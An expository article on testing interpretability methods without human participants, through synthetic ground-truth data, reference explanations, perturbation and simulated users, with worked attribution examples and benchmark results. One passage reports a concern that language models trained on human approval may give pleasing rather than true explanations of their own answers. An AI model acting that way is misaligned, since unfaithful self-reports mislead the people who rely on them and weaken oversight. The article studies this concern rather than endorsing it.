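# Testing interpretability methods without human studies: simulated data, reference explanations and perturbation

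## What the tests measure and why they are run without participants

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. It produces explanations of why a model gave a certain output, or of what some part of the model does. An explanation may be a set of highlighted words in a document, a diagram of components inside a network, a column of numbers or an ordinary sentence. It may also be wrong. For example, a method can highlight words that had no influence on the output, and the highlighting will look much the same as if they had.

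Researchers can test explanations by observing how people use them, but more often they compute a score. A computed test used in place of a study with human participants is called a proxy evaluation. Most proxy evaluations test feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to one output.

Four attribution methods recur in the literature. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. A steep slope means that a small change in the feature would change the output a lot. The gradient is misleading where the output has levelled off, because a feature that pushed the output to its maximum may have a slope of zero.

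*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. Feature i receives (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, where x is the real input, x′ is the neutral input (such as all zeros or a black image) and α runs from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that if the model is differentiable everywhere, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

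*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME switches off random subsets of an input's words or image patches, collects the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with most weight on the copies nearest the original. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution. SHAP, the last of the four, estimates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payout among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which features could be added.

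### An example with two right answers

Suppose a model has four yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and computes the score f = 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3. The formula doesn't use x4, but in the data x4 always equals x1. At the input (1,1,1,1) the score is 5, and there are at least two sensible ways to attribute that score to the features.

One method is to remove features one at a time by setting each to zero. Removing x1 lowers the score from 5 to 2, a loss of 3. Removing either x2 or x3 makes their product zero and lowers the score to 3, a loss of 2. Removing x4 changes nothing. The attribution is therefore (3,2,2,0), which adds up to 7 because x2 and x3 are each credited with the same two points.

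The Shapley calculation starts from (0,0,0,0), where the score is 0, and adds the features back in each of the 24 possible orders. Adding x1 always raises the score by 3. Adding x2 raises it by 2 if x3 is already present and by 0 otherwise. Since x3 comes before x2 in 12 of the 24 orders, the average for x2 is (12 × 2 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 1, and by symmetry x3 also gets 1. The attribution is (3,1,1,0), which sums to 5.

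| Calculation at (1,1,1,1) | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Shapley values, zero as replacement value | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0,0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Neither answer is wrong. The removal figures measure how far the score would drop if one feature were removed and the rest stayed the same, while the Shapley figures divide the five points among the features. The two gradient rows treat the formula as if the features could take values between 0 and 1, and one matches the removal figures while the other matches the Shapley figures. LIME can match either set or fall between them. A LIME-style linear model fitted to all sixteen on-off combinations, weighted equally, gives x2 and x3 a coefficient of 1 each. If a combination's weight is halved for every feature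 switched off, each coefficient becomes 1.33. The differences all come from the product x2·x3, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges in its conclusion that it does not address interactions between features.

The attribution (0,1,1,3), which assigns x1's value to x4, fits every record in the data as well as the Shapley values do, but it is false about the model. Tests therefore need to distinguish the features that determine the label in the data (data ground truth) from those that determine the trained model's output (model ground truth).

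### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would expect or accept. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many papers on language processing conflated the two, or measured one without specifying which.

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model's reasoning makes no sense. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation is still very likely an accurate account of the classifier, because "Posting" appears in 22% of the training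 examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe the reverse case, a system in which a separate component writes a justification for each output after being trained on justifications that people wrote. Its justifications will sound right because it learned to imitate people, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation that produced the output. In their hypothetical example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this kind, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models that explain their own answers, because training on human approval may favour pleasing explanations over true ones, and most evaluations of such explanations check only whether they meet human expectations.

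Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and with enough searching one can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. In the four-feature example, (3,1,1,0) is a good report of the model, but it omits the fact that x2 contributes nothing without x3.

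### What participants can and cannot settle

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels, and later work has largely kept this scheme.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the explanations in front of them. The natural comparison is with how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
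- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or name the change to the input that would alter the output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal definition of a good explanation and computes how well a method meets it.

Participant fees are a small part of what studies at the first two levels require. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, got ratings of 85 explanations by paying 167 people £2.75 each for a median of 15 minutes, less than £500 in total. Doshi-Velez and Kim point to the need for ethics approval, the time of highly trained experts and careful design to exclude confounding factors. Researchers can also generate thousands of different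 explanations in an afternoon by varying a method's settings, and no series of human studies could test them at that rate.

Most papers that introduce an explanation method therefore don't include a user study. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed 312 such papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 33% offered only hand-picked examples. Among the papers with a user study, 23% recruited domain experts, which is about 5% of all 312.

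In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower share, 0.7%, or 128 human studies among 18,254 papers. The two figures differ mostly because of method. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed studies that appear only in the body of a paper. Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves but kept to prestigious venues. The 0.7% is best taken as a floor, though Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Perhaps more telling, 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some of the expert studies had two or three participants.

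Even with more money and time, human studies would have a deeper problem, because participants do not see the model's computation either. They see an input, an output and an explanation, and have to guess what connects them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that participants who understood the model would not need the explanation. If a heat map on a photograph of a bird highlights the background, either the model relies on the background or the heat map is wrong, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) list the four combinations of sound or flawed model with faithful or unfaithful explanation, and mark only one in which a person judging by appearances reaches the right conclusion.

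Measuring what users achieve, rather than what they think, has limits as a test of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing and trust the model more when they see them, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation is random.

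Tasks in which people predict the model's output come closer to measuring faithfulness, though the check comes from comparing their predictions with the model's actual output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most appropriate for classes of model or explanation already validated with people. Otherwise, they thought it suited mainly methods too immature for a human study, or cases where one would be unethical. In one of their examples, a researcher may present a sparser model as more interpretable only if earlier experiments have shown that sparseness helps people.

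Later authors used the term more broadly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) applies "functionally-grounded" to tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model. The condition cannot apply to these tests in the same way, because participants have no means of validating faithfulness. It still applies to claims about how people will use an explanation. For example, a good faithfulness score for a set of SHAP values does not show that a doctor will read them correctly.

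### Four ways to do without participants

The first way is to use data for which the right answer is known beforehand. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) generated data from equations, trained networks on the data and compared LIME's coefficients with the equations. One of their datasets had 54 loan applications with three features each. A good result supports the claim that the method recovers the truth on models like these, but applying that claim to a model that nobody can write down as a formula requires a further inference. Even when the formula is known, researchers may have to choose the answer key. If f = 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3, they can mark down any method that credits x4, but they still have to choose between (3,1,1,0) and (3,2,2,0). Amiri and colleagues made such a choice by running the last steps of LIME on the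 true data, which put the answer into LIME's own format.

Other researchers compare the explanation with a reference explanation, such as words that human annotators marked as important or the output of an established method. This shows only how closely the two agree. If SHAP's (3,1,1,0) is the reference, (3,2,2,0) scores lower even though it is equally correct. If the reference comes from annotators, the score tends to measure plausibility, and an explanation that correctly reports the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would score poorly.

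Perturbation means changing the input or the model and observing the output. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2, which supports the attribution of 3. This shows that x1 has a causal effect on the output, but the size of the effect is established only for this replacement value and with the other features unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg trace many removal tests to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. That assumption fails in this example, because removing x2 and x3 together lowers the score by 2, while the drops from removing each separately add up to 4. The test also gave the model an input with x1 = 0 and x4 = 1, a combination absent from the data. Such an out-of-distribution input is not a problem for a formula, but it may be for a trained network.

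The remaining option is to replace the participant with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users alongside human ones as early as 2016. For example, a simple program could receive an attribution and predict the score after some features are set to zero by subtracting their attributions from the original score of 5. If x2 is removed, the true score is 3. The program predicts 5 − 1 = 4 from the attribution (3,1,1,0) and 5 − 2 = 3 from (3,2,2,0), so only the second prediction is right. If x2 and x3 are both removed, the first attribution gives the correct score, 3, and the second gives 1. Correct predictions support the claim that the explanation contains enough information for this program to do this task. A human might do better or worse with the same numbers.

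### A crowded field

Each of these ways of testing has many variants. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a metric for explanations or a new version of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups. Half of the groups come from five papers or fewer, and eight come from a single paper. The largest group, with 119 papers, covers metrics that compare an explanation with a known or annotated answer, so it includes both synthetic data and human annotations. The next largest, with 75, covers metrics that remove or alter the features an explanation ranks highly. Eighteen groups are meant to measure faithfulness directly. Only two have been applied to natural-language explanations in published work.

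These figures count newly proposed metrics, not how often metrics are used, because the reviewers left out papers that merely applied an existing one. A group with one source may therefore still be widely used. The count does show that researchers keep proposing new measures of the same property without settling on one, and their terms have become inconsistent as a result. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Nauta and colleagues call that "correctness" and use "fidelity" for a test of whether an explanation, used as a small model itself, reproduces the larger model's outputs. In their sample, 73 papers measured exactly one property of their explanations, often coherence, the survey's name for agreement with what people already believe.

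There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* noted this in 2024, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem, because the available proxies make different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues advise scoring a random or naive explanation alongside the real one as a negative control, because a faithfulness score of 0.7 means little if a random explanation scores 0.65.

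## Generating data in which the important features are known

A researcher who invents a dataset decides which features determine the labels, and so has an answer key before any explanation method runs. Amiri and colleagues did this with equations. Later benchmarks range from tables to computer-rendered birds, but the procedure has changed little:

1. Choose a rule that turns features into labels.
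2. Decide how strongly the features correlate.
3. Generate the data.
4. Train a model on the data.
5. Work out how important each feature truly is.
6. Run the explanation methods on the model.
7. Score how closely each explanation matches the true importances.

Every step leaves some choice open, and the choice at step 5 can decide which method wins.

### From the rule to the trained model

The easiest rule to defend is a weighted sum such as y = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, because x3 clearly has the largest weight. Such a rule is also an easy test. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of generated tables. On its linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a removal-based measure of faithfulness.

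Rules in which features interact reveal more of the differences between methods, but they may have more than one right answer, as with the product x2·x3 earlier. A compromise is to pass each feature through its own curve and add up the results. A feature's importance then varies from record to record, but the features still don't interact. XAI-Bench also has a rule that gives the features weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on when their sum is positive, and reverses the order of the weights otherwise. A method that ranks the features the same way for every record will be badly wrong on about half of the records.

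The correct explanation is clearest when features are independent, because no feature can stand in for another. Features in real tabular data are rarely independent, so XAI-Bench has a setting, ρ, for the correlation between every pair of features. As Liu and colleagues raised ρ, explanations generally became less faithful, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) ran XAI-Bench with five methods and found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. A benchmark with only independent features will therefore tend to overstate how well the methods perform, so it is worth generating data from the same rule at several values of ρ.

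Some researchers add random noise to the labels because real labels contain errors. Noise also limits how accurate any model can be. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 capped accuracy at about 84% on two of the generated tasks. A model is more likely to learn the rule when there is plenty of data and little noise.

Researchers can train a model on the generated data or set its weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs generated data with neural networks whose weights were set by hand, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Researchers know exactly what such a network computes, but it may behave quite differently from the trained networks that people want explained. A trained network may ignore the planted features, so researchers have to check for that separately.

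One safeguard is to explain only the records that the model gets right. Amiri and colleagues, for example, gave LIME 10,000 records from their travel-time dataset that both of their networks had classified correctly. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a model that used x4 in place of x1 in the earlier four-feature example would predict every label correctly while relying on the wrong feature.

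Without such a safeguard, a good explanation can score badly on a hard dataset. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025), Moustafa combined twelve rules into 4,082 datasets of 10,000 records and 48 features, and stored the rule and features behind each record's label. Moustafa then trained a model on each dataset and kept eleven datasets that ranged from easy to hard to predict. The final score gives the harder ones more weight. But a model that predicts poorly has probably not learned the rule, so an accurate explanation of that model will lose marks on the datasets that count most.

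### From the trained model to a score

The least disputable reference explanation is a list of the features in the rule that generated the data, but it cannot show whether a method estimates their relative importance correctly. To test that, a researcher can use the slope of the output with respect to each feature, the change in output after removing the feature, or its Shapley value. Each of these can be calculated for the rule (data ground truth) or for the trained model (model ground truth). A reference calculated for the model remains valid even if the model learned something other than the rule.

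The methods also need comparable settings. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of on-off combinations of features, may do badly because the researcher allowed it too few samples. Twenty-five samples are plenty for three features, which have eight combinations, but may be too few for an image divided into ten patches, which has 1,024.

The simplest scores compare the list of features an explanation identifies with the list of true features. Moustafa measures what share of the true features an explanation finds and how many false ones it adds. Other scores compare the order of the features or the full distribution of importance.

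### Exact Shapley values from Gaussian data

A Shapley value depends on the model's average output when only some of the features are known. Estimating that average from real data requires records that match on the known features, and with many features there may be no such records. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing features from distributions they specify, such as the multivariate Gaussian. If two Gaussian features x1 and x2 have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and x2 equals a, then x1 follows a normal distribution with mean ρ·a and variance 1 − ρ². A similar formula covers any number of features, so the researcher can sample the unknown features given the known ones and estimate the model's average output to any precision.

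For example, suppose a model computes f = 2·x1 and ignores x2, the features have a correlation of 0.5, and both equal 1. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x2 is known (because the expected value of x1 is then 0.5), and 2 whenever x1 is known. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known gives x1 a value of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and x2 a value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The unused feature receives a quarter of the credit, and it would receive almost half if the correlation were 0.99.

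XAI-Bench also offers a version that samples the unknown features independently of the known ones, which gives (2,0). Liu and colleagues recommend this version for questions about the model, such as why it refused a loan, and the first version for questions about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug. Both versions are exact, but they can rank the same explanations differently.

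Using the first version, Liu and colleagues trained a network on an additive curved rule with ρ = 0.5 and correlated each method's attributions with the true Shapley values. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that allows for dependent features, scored 0.930. SHAP scored 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random numbers 0.004. breakDown, which greedily picks the features with the greatest effect on the output, scored lowest, at −0.127.

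Another score, monotonicity, checks whether the effects of features follow the explanation's ranking as the researcher adds them one by one. Liu and colleagues point out that breakDown, which came first, uses a greedy procedure that suits this score particularly well. Its first place means little in any case, since it scored 0.562 and random numbers scored 0.525.

The main practical limit is computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million. Alkhonini and Fkih found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. Liu and colleagues, who do not present the library as a replacement for human studies, advise researchers to develop and debug a method on generated data, then run human trials on real data.

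### Birds with removable parts

Images are harder, because blanking out part of a photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the training data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth solved this in *FunnyBirds* (2023) by rendering cartoon birds from a neutral body and five kinds of part: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They drew several versions of each part, which allow 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.

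To remove a beak, the researcher renders the scene again without it, so the background appears where the beak was. Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set so that such pictures are not out-of-distribution inputs. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so during training every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct, with equal probability.

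The true importance of a part is the drop in the model's score for the correct species when that part is removed. This measure can understate the importance of redundant parts. Suppose the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird. Removing either one hardly changes the score, so both get a true importance near zero, although the model needs at least one of them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time measures importance as if the model processed each part separately. They add other tests, including one that gives the highest score to an explanation that covers any set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

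The evaluation covered 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The methods were fairly good at finding important areas but unreliable at estimating how important each one was. Their ranking also depended on the network. For example, RISE and Input×Gradient changed order across the three standard networks. RISE covers random areas of the image and records the effect on the output, while Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel.

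Other image benchmarks use simpler constructions. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed sixteen of them. BAM pastes objects into scenes, such as a dog into a bedroom, and trains one model to name the object and another to name the scene. A sound method should give the dog more importance in the first model than in the second. Focus arranges photographs of different classes in a mosaic and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls on that class's tiles. If two of four tiles show cats, a map for the cat class with 80% of its weight on them scores 0.8, and a map with its weight spread evenly scores 0.5. Focus needs no retraining, but a mosaic is an unusual input for a model trained on single photographs.

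*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background carries no information about the shape, so the paper uses the shape's outline as the reference explanation. It rejects using a bird's outline this way in photographs, because a model may recognise a bird partly by its surroundings.

### One framework for three kinds of data

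In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend the removal idea used in FunnyBirds to other data. They define the true importance of component j as g_j = f(x) − f(x without j), where f is the trained model's output. This importance therefore describes the model, and they argue that it is valid however accurate the model is. They needed that argument for the time series, where the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was only 0.63.

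The first kind of data consists of black silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. Some of the 50 species differ only in colour, so 47 remain. Removing a part means setting its pixels to the background value.

For the time series, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti trace the outline of each silhouette and record each point's distance from a fixed centre, which gives up to 1,251 values. To remove a part, they delete it from the picture and trace the outline again. The fixed centre keeps the distances comparable, but a shorter outline shifts later points to earlier positions, so removing a part may change more of the series than the values for that part.

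The tabular data has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 if

0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

and 0 otherwise. A small neural network learned this rule almost perfectly. "Removing" a feature here means lowering it by one step, so x1 = 0.90 becomes 0.89. This avoids having to choose a replacement value and keeps every altered record within the range of the training data.

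Three scores compare an explanation e with the truth g. The first two treat importance as a distribution, so e and g must each be scaled to add up to 1.

- SIM = Σ min(e_j, g_j). This is the overlap between the two distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for identical.
- KL divergence = Σ g_j · log(g_j/(e_j + ε) + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better, and the penalty is heavy when an explanation gives almost nothing to a component that matters.
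- AUC measures how well the explanation separates important elements from randomly drawn ones. For each threshold τ, TPR(τ) is the share of important elements with e_j ≥ τ, and FPR(τ) is the same share among the random elements. AUC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. Random maps score about 0.5.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti print the last formula as the integral of TPR(τ)·FPR(τ), which is not the area under that curve. A random map with evenly spread values would score 1/3 under the printed version. They treat 0.5 as the score of a random map, so they presumably computed the usual area under the curve.

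They count nine methods in the comparison, including two variants of T-SHAP, a Shapley method for time series. The comparison also includes DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a neutral input, and LORE, which fits simple rules to records near the one being explained. Only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds of data.

| Method | Silhouettes: SIM / AUC / KL | Time series: SIM / AUC / KL | Tabular: SIM / KL |
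|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 / 0.500 / 1.903 | – | 0.980 / 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 / 0.510 / 1.905 | – | 0.642 / 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 / 0.555 / 1.895 | – | 0.636 / 2.011 |
| LIME | 0.293 / 0.932 / 1.217 | 0.442 / 0.646 / 0.907 | 0.560 / 3.806 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 / 0.848 / 1.551 | 0.007 / 0.500 / 5.315 | 0.601 / 2.315 |
| RISE | 0.343 / 0.573 / 1.915 | 0.522 / 0.709 / 0.790 | – |
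| T-SHAP (ROI) | – | 0.386 / 0.490 / 1.784 | – |
| T-SHAP (Window) | – | 0.424 / 0.490 / 1.055 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 / 1.204 |

No method performs best in every case. KernelSHAP's SIM on the time series is near zero, probably because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, while the true importances belong to whole segments.

### How LIME came first and last on the same images

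On the silhouettes, LIME had the best AUC, the best KL divergence and the worst SIM. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti attribute the AUC to how LIME divides an image into patches. The patches separate the bird from the background, so LIME gives the background almost no weight, but it still doesn't find the right parts of the bird.

A six-cell image is enough to reproduce the effect. Three cells contain a bird's beak, wing and tail, one part per cell, with true importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The other three contain background. Explanation A assigns a third of the importance to each bird cell, while explanation B assigns all of it to the beak.

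| | SIM | AUC | KL (ε = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: even over the bird | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| B: beak only | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.20 |

A scores better on AUC and KL, and B scores better on SIM. AUC here compares the bird's cells with the three background cells and depends only on whether the bird's cells rank higher, so missing the beak's importance doesn't lower A's score. B does worse on KL because it assigns no importance to the wing and tail, and how much worse depends on ε. Setting ε to one ten-millionth raises B's KL from 1.20 to 2.58, although neither the explanation nor the ground truth has changed.

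The SIM averages are also less informative than they look. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.430, which is close to the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that average. It follows that at least two thirds of the images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. The same holds for Gradient and DeepLIFT. These methods matched the truth closely on some images and nearly missed it on others, whereas LIME, with a standard deviation of 0.164, was mediocre more consistently. (The standard deviation given for KernelSHAP's SIM, 1.210, is impossible for such a score. It is identical to the one for its KL divergence, which suggests a copying error.)

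### Why the gradient won on the tabular data

The reference importances for the tabular data come from lowering each feature by 0.01 and recording the change, which is how one would estimate a slope numerically. They are therefore almost the same as the gradient, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the importances are scaled to add up to 1. This makes Gradient's SIM of 0.980 on these data less decisive than it looks.

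For example, at the record (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) the weighted sum in the rule is 0.494 + 0.177 + 0.020 = 0.690. Lowering each feature by one step reduces the sum by 0.0013, 0.0028 and 0.0019, giving shares of (0.21, 0.46, 0.32). Setting each feature to zero removes its whole term, and the shares become (0.72, 0.26, 0.03). The first feature is the least important by the first definition and the most important by the second, because the sine curve has nearly levelled off at 0.9. The SIM between the two answer keys is only 0.50.

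Integrated Gradients from zero adds up the slope along the whole path, so for a sum of separate terms it reproduces the set-to-zero figures exactly. The winner depends on which key the researcher uses:

| SIM at (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Truth: lower by one step | Truth: set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These figures describe the sum inside the rule, but the experiment used a trained network's probability that the sum exceeds 0.6. If that probability depends only on the sum, using it multiplies all three slopes by the same factor, so Gradient still matches the one-step key almost perfectly. The set-to-zero key would change, however. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero takes the sum below 0.6 and setting x3 to zero does not, so with a sharp classifier this key would give x1 and x2 equal importance and x3 none. The two keys would still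 disagree, and Integrated Gradients would lose its perfect score.

The published results fit this account. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP all used zero as the replacement value, and they scored within 0.041 of one another, far behind Gradient. Rescoring the same explanations with a key that sets features to zero would test the account directly. Until someone does that, Gradient's score of 0.980 mainly confirms that it measures the effect of a small change, which it does by construction. The score is weak evidence that Gradient explains this network better in any other sense.

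One-step removal has a further problem on a classifier. Far from the boundary, the probability is almost flat, so a step of 0.01 changes it very little. Scaling the importances to add up to 1 can make these tiny changes look as large as changes near the boundary, and the key may then rank features by differences too small to matter.

A definition of true importance favours the methods that compute the same quantity. SHAPR led the XAI-Bench comparison when the answer key consisted of Shapley values that allow for correlation between features, the quantity SHAPR estimates. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) confirms its answer key by showing that LIME's explanations resemble it, so a high score for LIME on the same data cannot count as independent evidence.

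A test can still be informative when the method is designed to produce the same quantity as the answer key. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, studied networks that produce a separate linear formula for each record, with the coefficients as the explanation. They used the slopes of the true rule as the answer key and trained their own version to make its coefficients behave like local slopes. In their test, the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905. Their version gave 0.656 and 0.913, while the original network gave −0.005 and 0.009, even though the two had almost the same prediction error (0.0118 and 0.0115).

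The original design would also fail under other definitions of importance. Hammer and colleagues give the example y = x1 + 3·x2 at the point (2,4), where y is 14. An explanation with coefficients of 7 and 0 also produces 14, but it credits x1 with all of it. The correct answer is (1,3) if importance means the slope for each feature, and (2,12) if it means how much y falls when the feature is set to zero. The explanation is wrong under both definitions. A researcher who builds reference explanations from two different definitions can see which conclusions hold under both.

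### What carries over to real data

Surface realism seems to matter less than one might expect. Hesse and colleagues added photographic backgrounds and textured parts to FunnyBirds, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Other simplifications are more serious. In real data, features correlate in irregular ways, labels may depend on things nobody recorded, and nobody can list the parts of an ordinary photograph.

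Liu and colleagues tried to make simulated data more like real tabular data. For a wine-quality dataset with eleven features, they measured the correlations between features, generated Gaussian features with the same correlations, and labelled each simulated wine according to the most similar real ones. Interpretability methods gave similar explanations for models trained on the real and the simulated wines, which supports using the simulated data in place of the real data.

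Measured against the true Shapley values, the top four methods ranked in the same order on the simulated wines as on the artificial rule with ρ = 0.5: SHAPR, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, a method that combines a local linear model with similar training examples. On a simulated forest-fire dataset, MAPLE ranked above LIME. On a score computed by removing features and retraining the model, SHAPR ranked first on the artificial rule but last on the wines, below random numbers. Liu and colleagues had also switched from a neural network to a decision tree, so the data may not be the only cause. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a ranking will hold for another dataset and model.

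The review by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart supports the same conclusion for images. The sixteen benchmarks covered 32 explanation methods in total, and the best method varied between benchmarks, although some methods never came first in any. The benchmarks used different models, tested different selections of methods and defined ground truth differently, so the review cannot show which of these differences caused the results to vary.

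No benchmark can directly test whether a ranking of methods on synthetic data matches the true ranking on real data, because the important features in real data are not known. Hesse and colleagues believe that their findings translate well to real data, mainly because several agree with earlier work. For example, a human study had reached the same unfavourable conclusion about ProtoPNet, a network that explains its outputs by pointing to similar training images. Such agreement is encouraging for individual findings, but it is not a comparison of whole rankings. Another of their results also contradicted earlier tests that removed single pixels.

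Their more modest argument, that a benchmark of this kind is useful for as long as methods struggle with it, holds up better. If a method cannot explain a network that recognises cartoon birds by five parts, there is little reason to trust it on photographs. Success on the cartoons does not show that a method will work on photographs, which are harder.

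## Checking that the model relies on the planted features

In the earlier four-feature example, the rule was 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3 and x4 always equalled x1. The model f computes this rule. A second model, g = 3·x4 + 2·x2·x3, gives the same output as f on every record but does not use x1. At the input (1,1,1,1), the Shapley values are (3,1,1,0) for f and (0,1,1,3) for g.

In a benchmark built on the rule, the reference explanation credits x1. If someone trains a model on these data and happens to get g, an accurate explanation of g has a SIM score of only 0.4 against this reference, while the false explanation (3,1,1,0) scores 1, the maximum. The designer knows what determines the label, but the explanation is meant to describe the model, and the data give no reason to prefer f to g.

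Graph neural networks make predictions about sets of connected nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. Benchmarks for these networks usually attach a small pattern to a random graph, let the pattern determine the label, and check whether the explanation highlights it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, gave an early warning that a model may not have used the planted pattern. The paper's code offers three tasks of its own, called infection, community and saturation. *BAGEL* (2022), a graph benchmark, repeats the concern.

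### When a poor score is the model's fault

An explanation can score badly against a planted answer either because it is wrong about the model or because the model did not learn the planted rule, and the score alone does not show which. Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. One of Rahnama's examples is OpenXAI, a benchmark that generates clusters of records and randomly chooses which features matter in each. The trained network separated one cluster from its neighbour using a feature that the answer key listed as unimportant in that cluster, so an explanation that correctly reported this would get a lower score.

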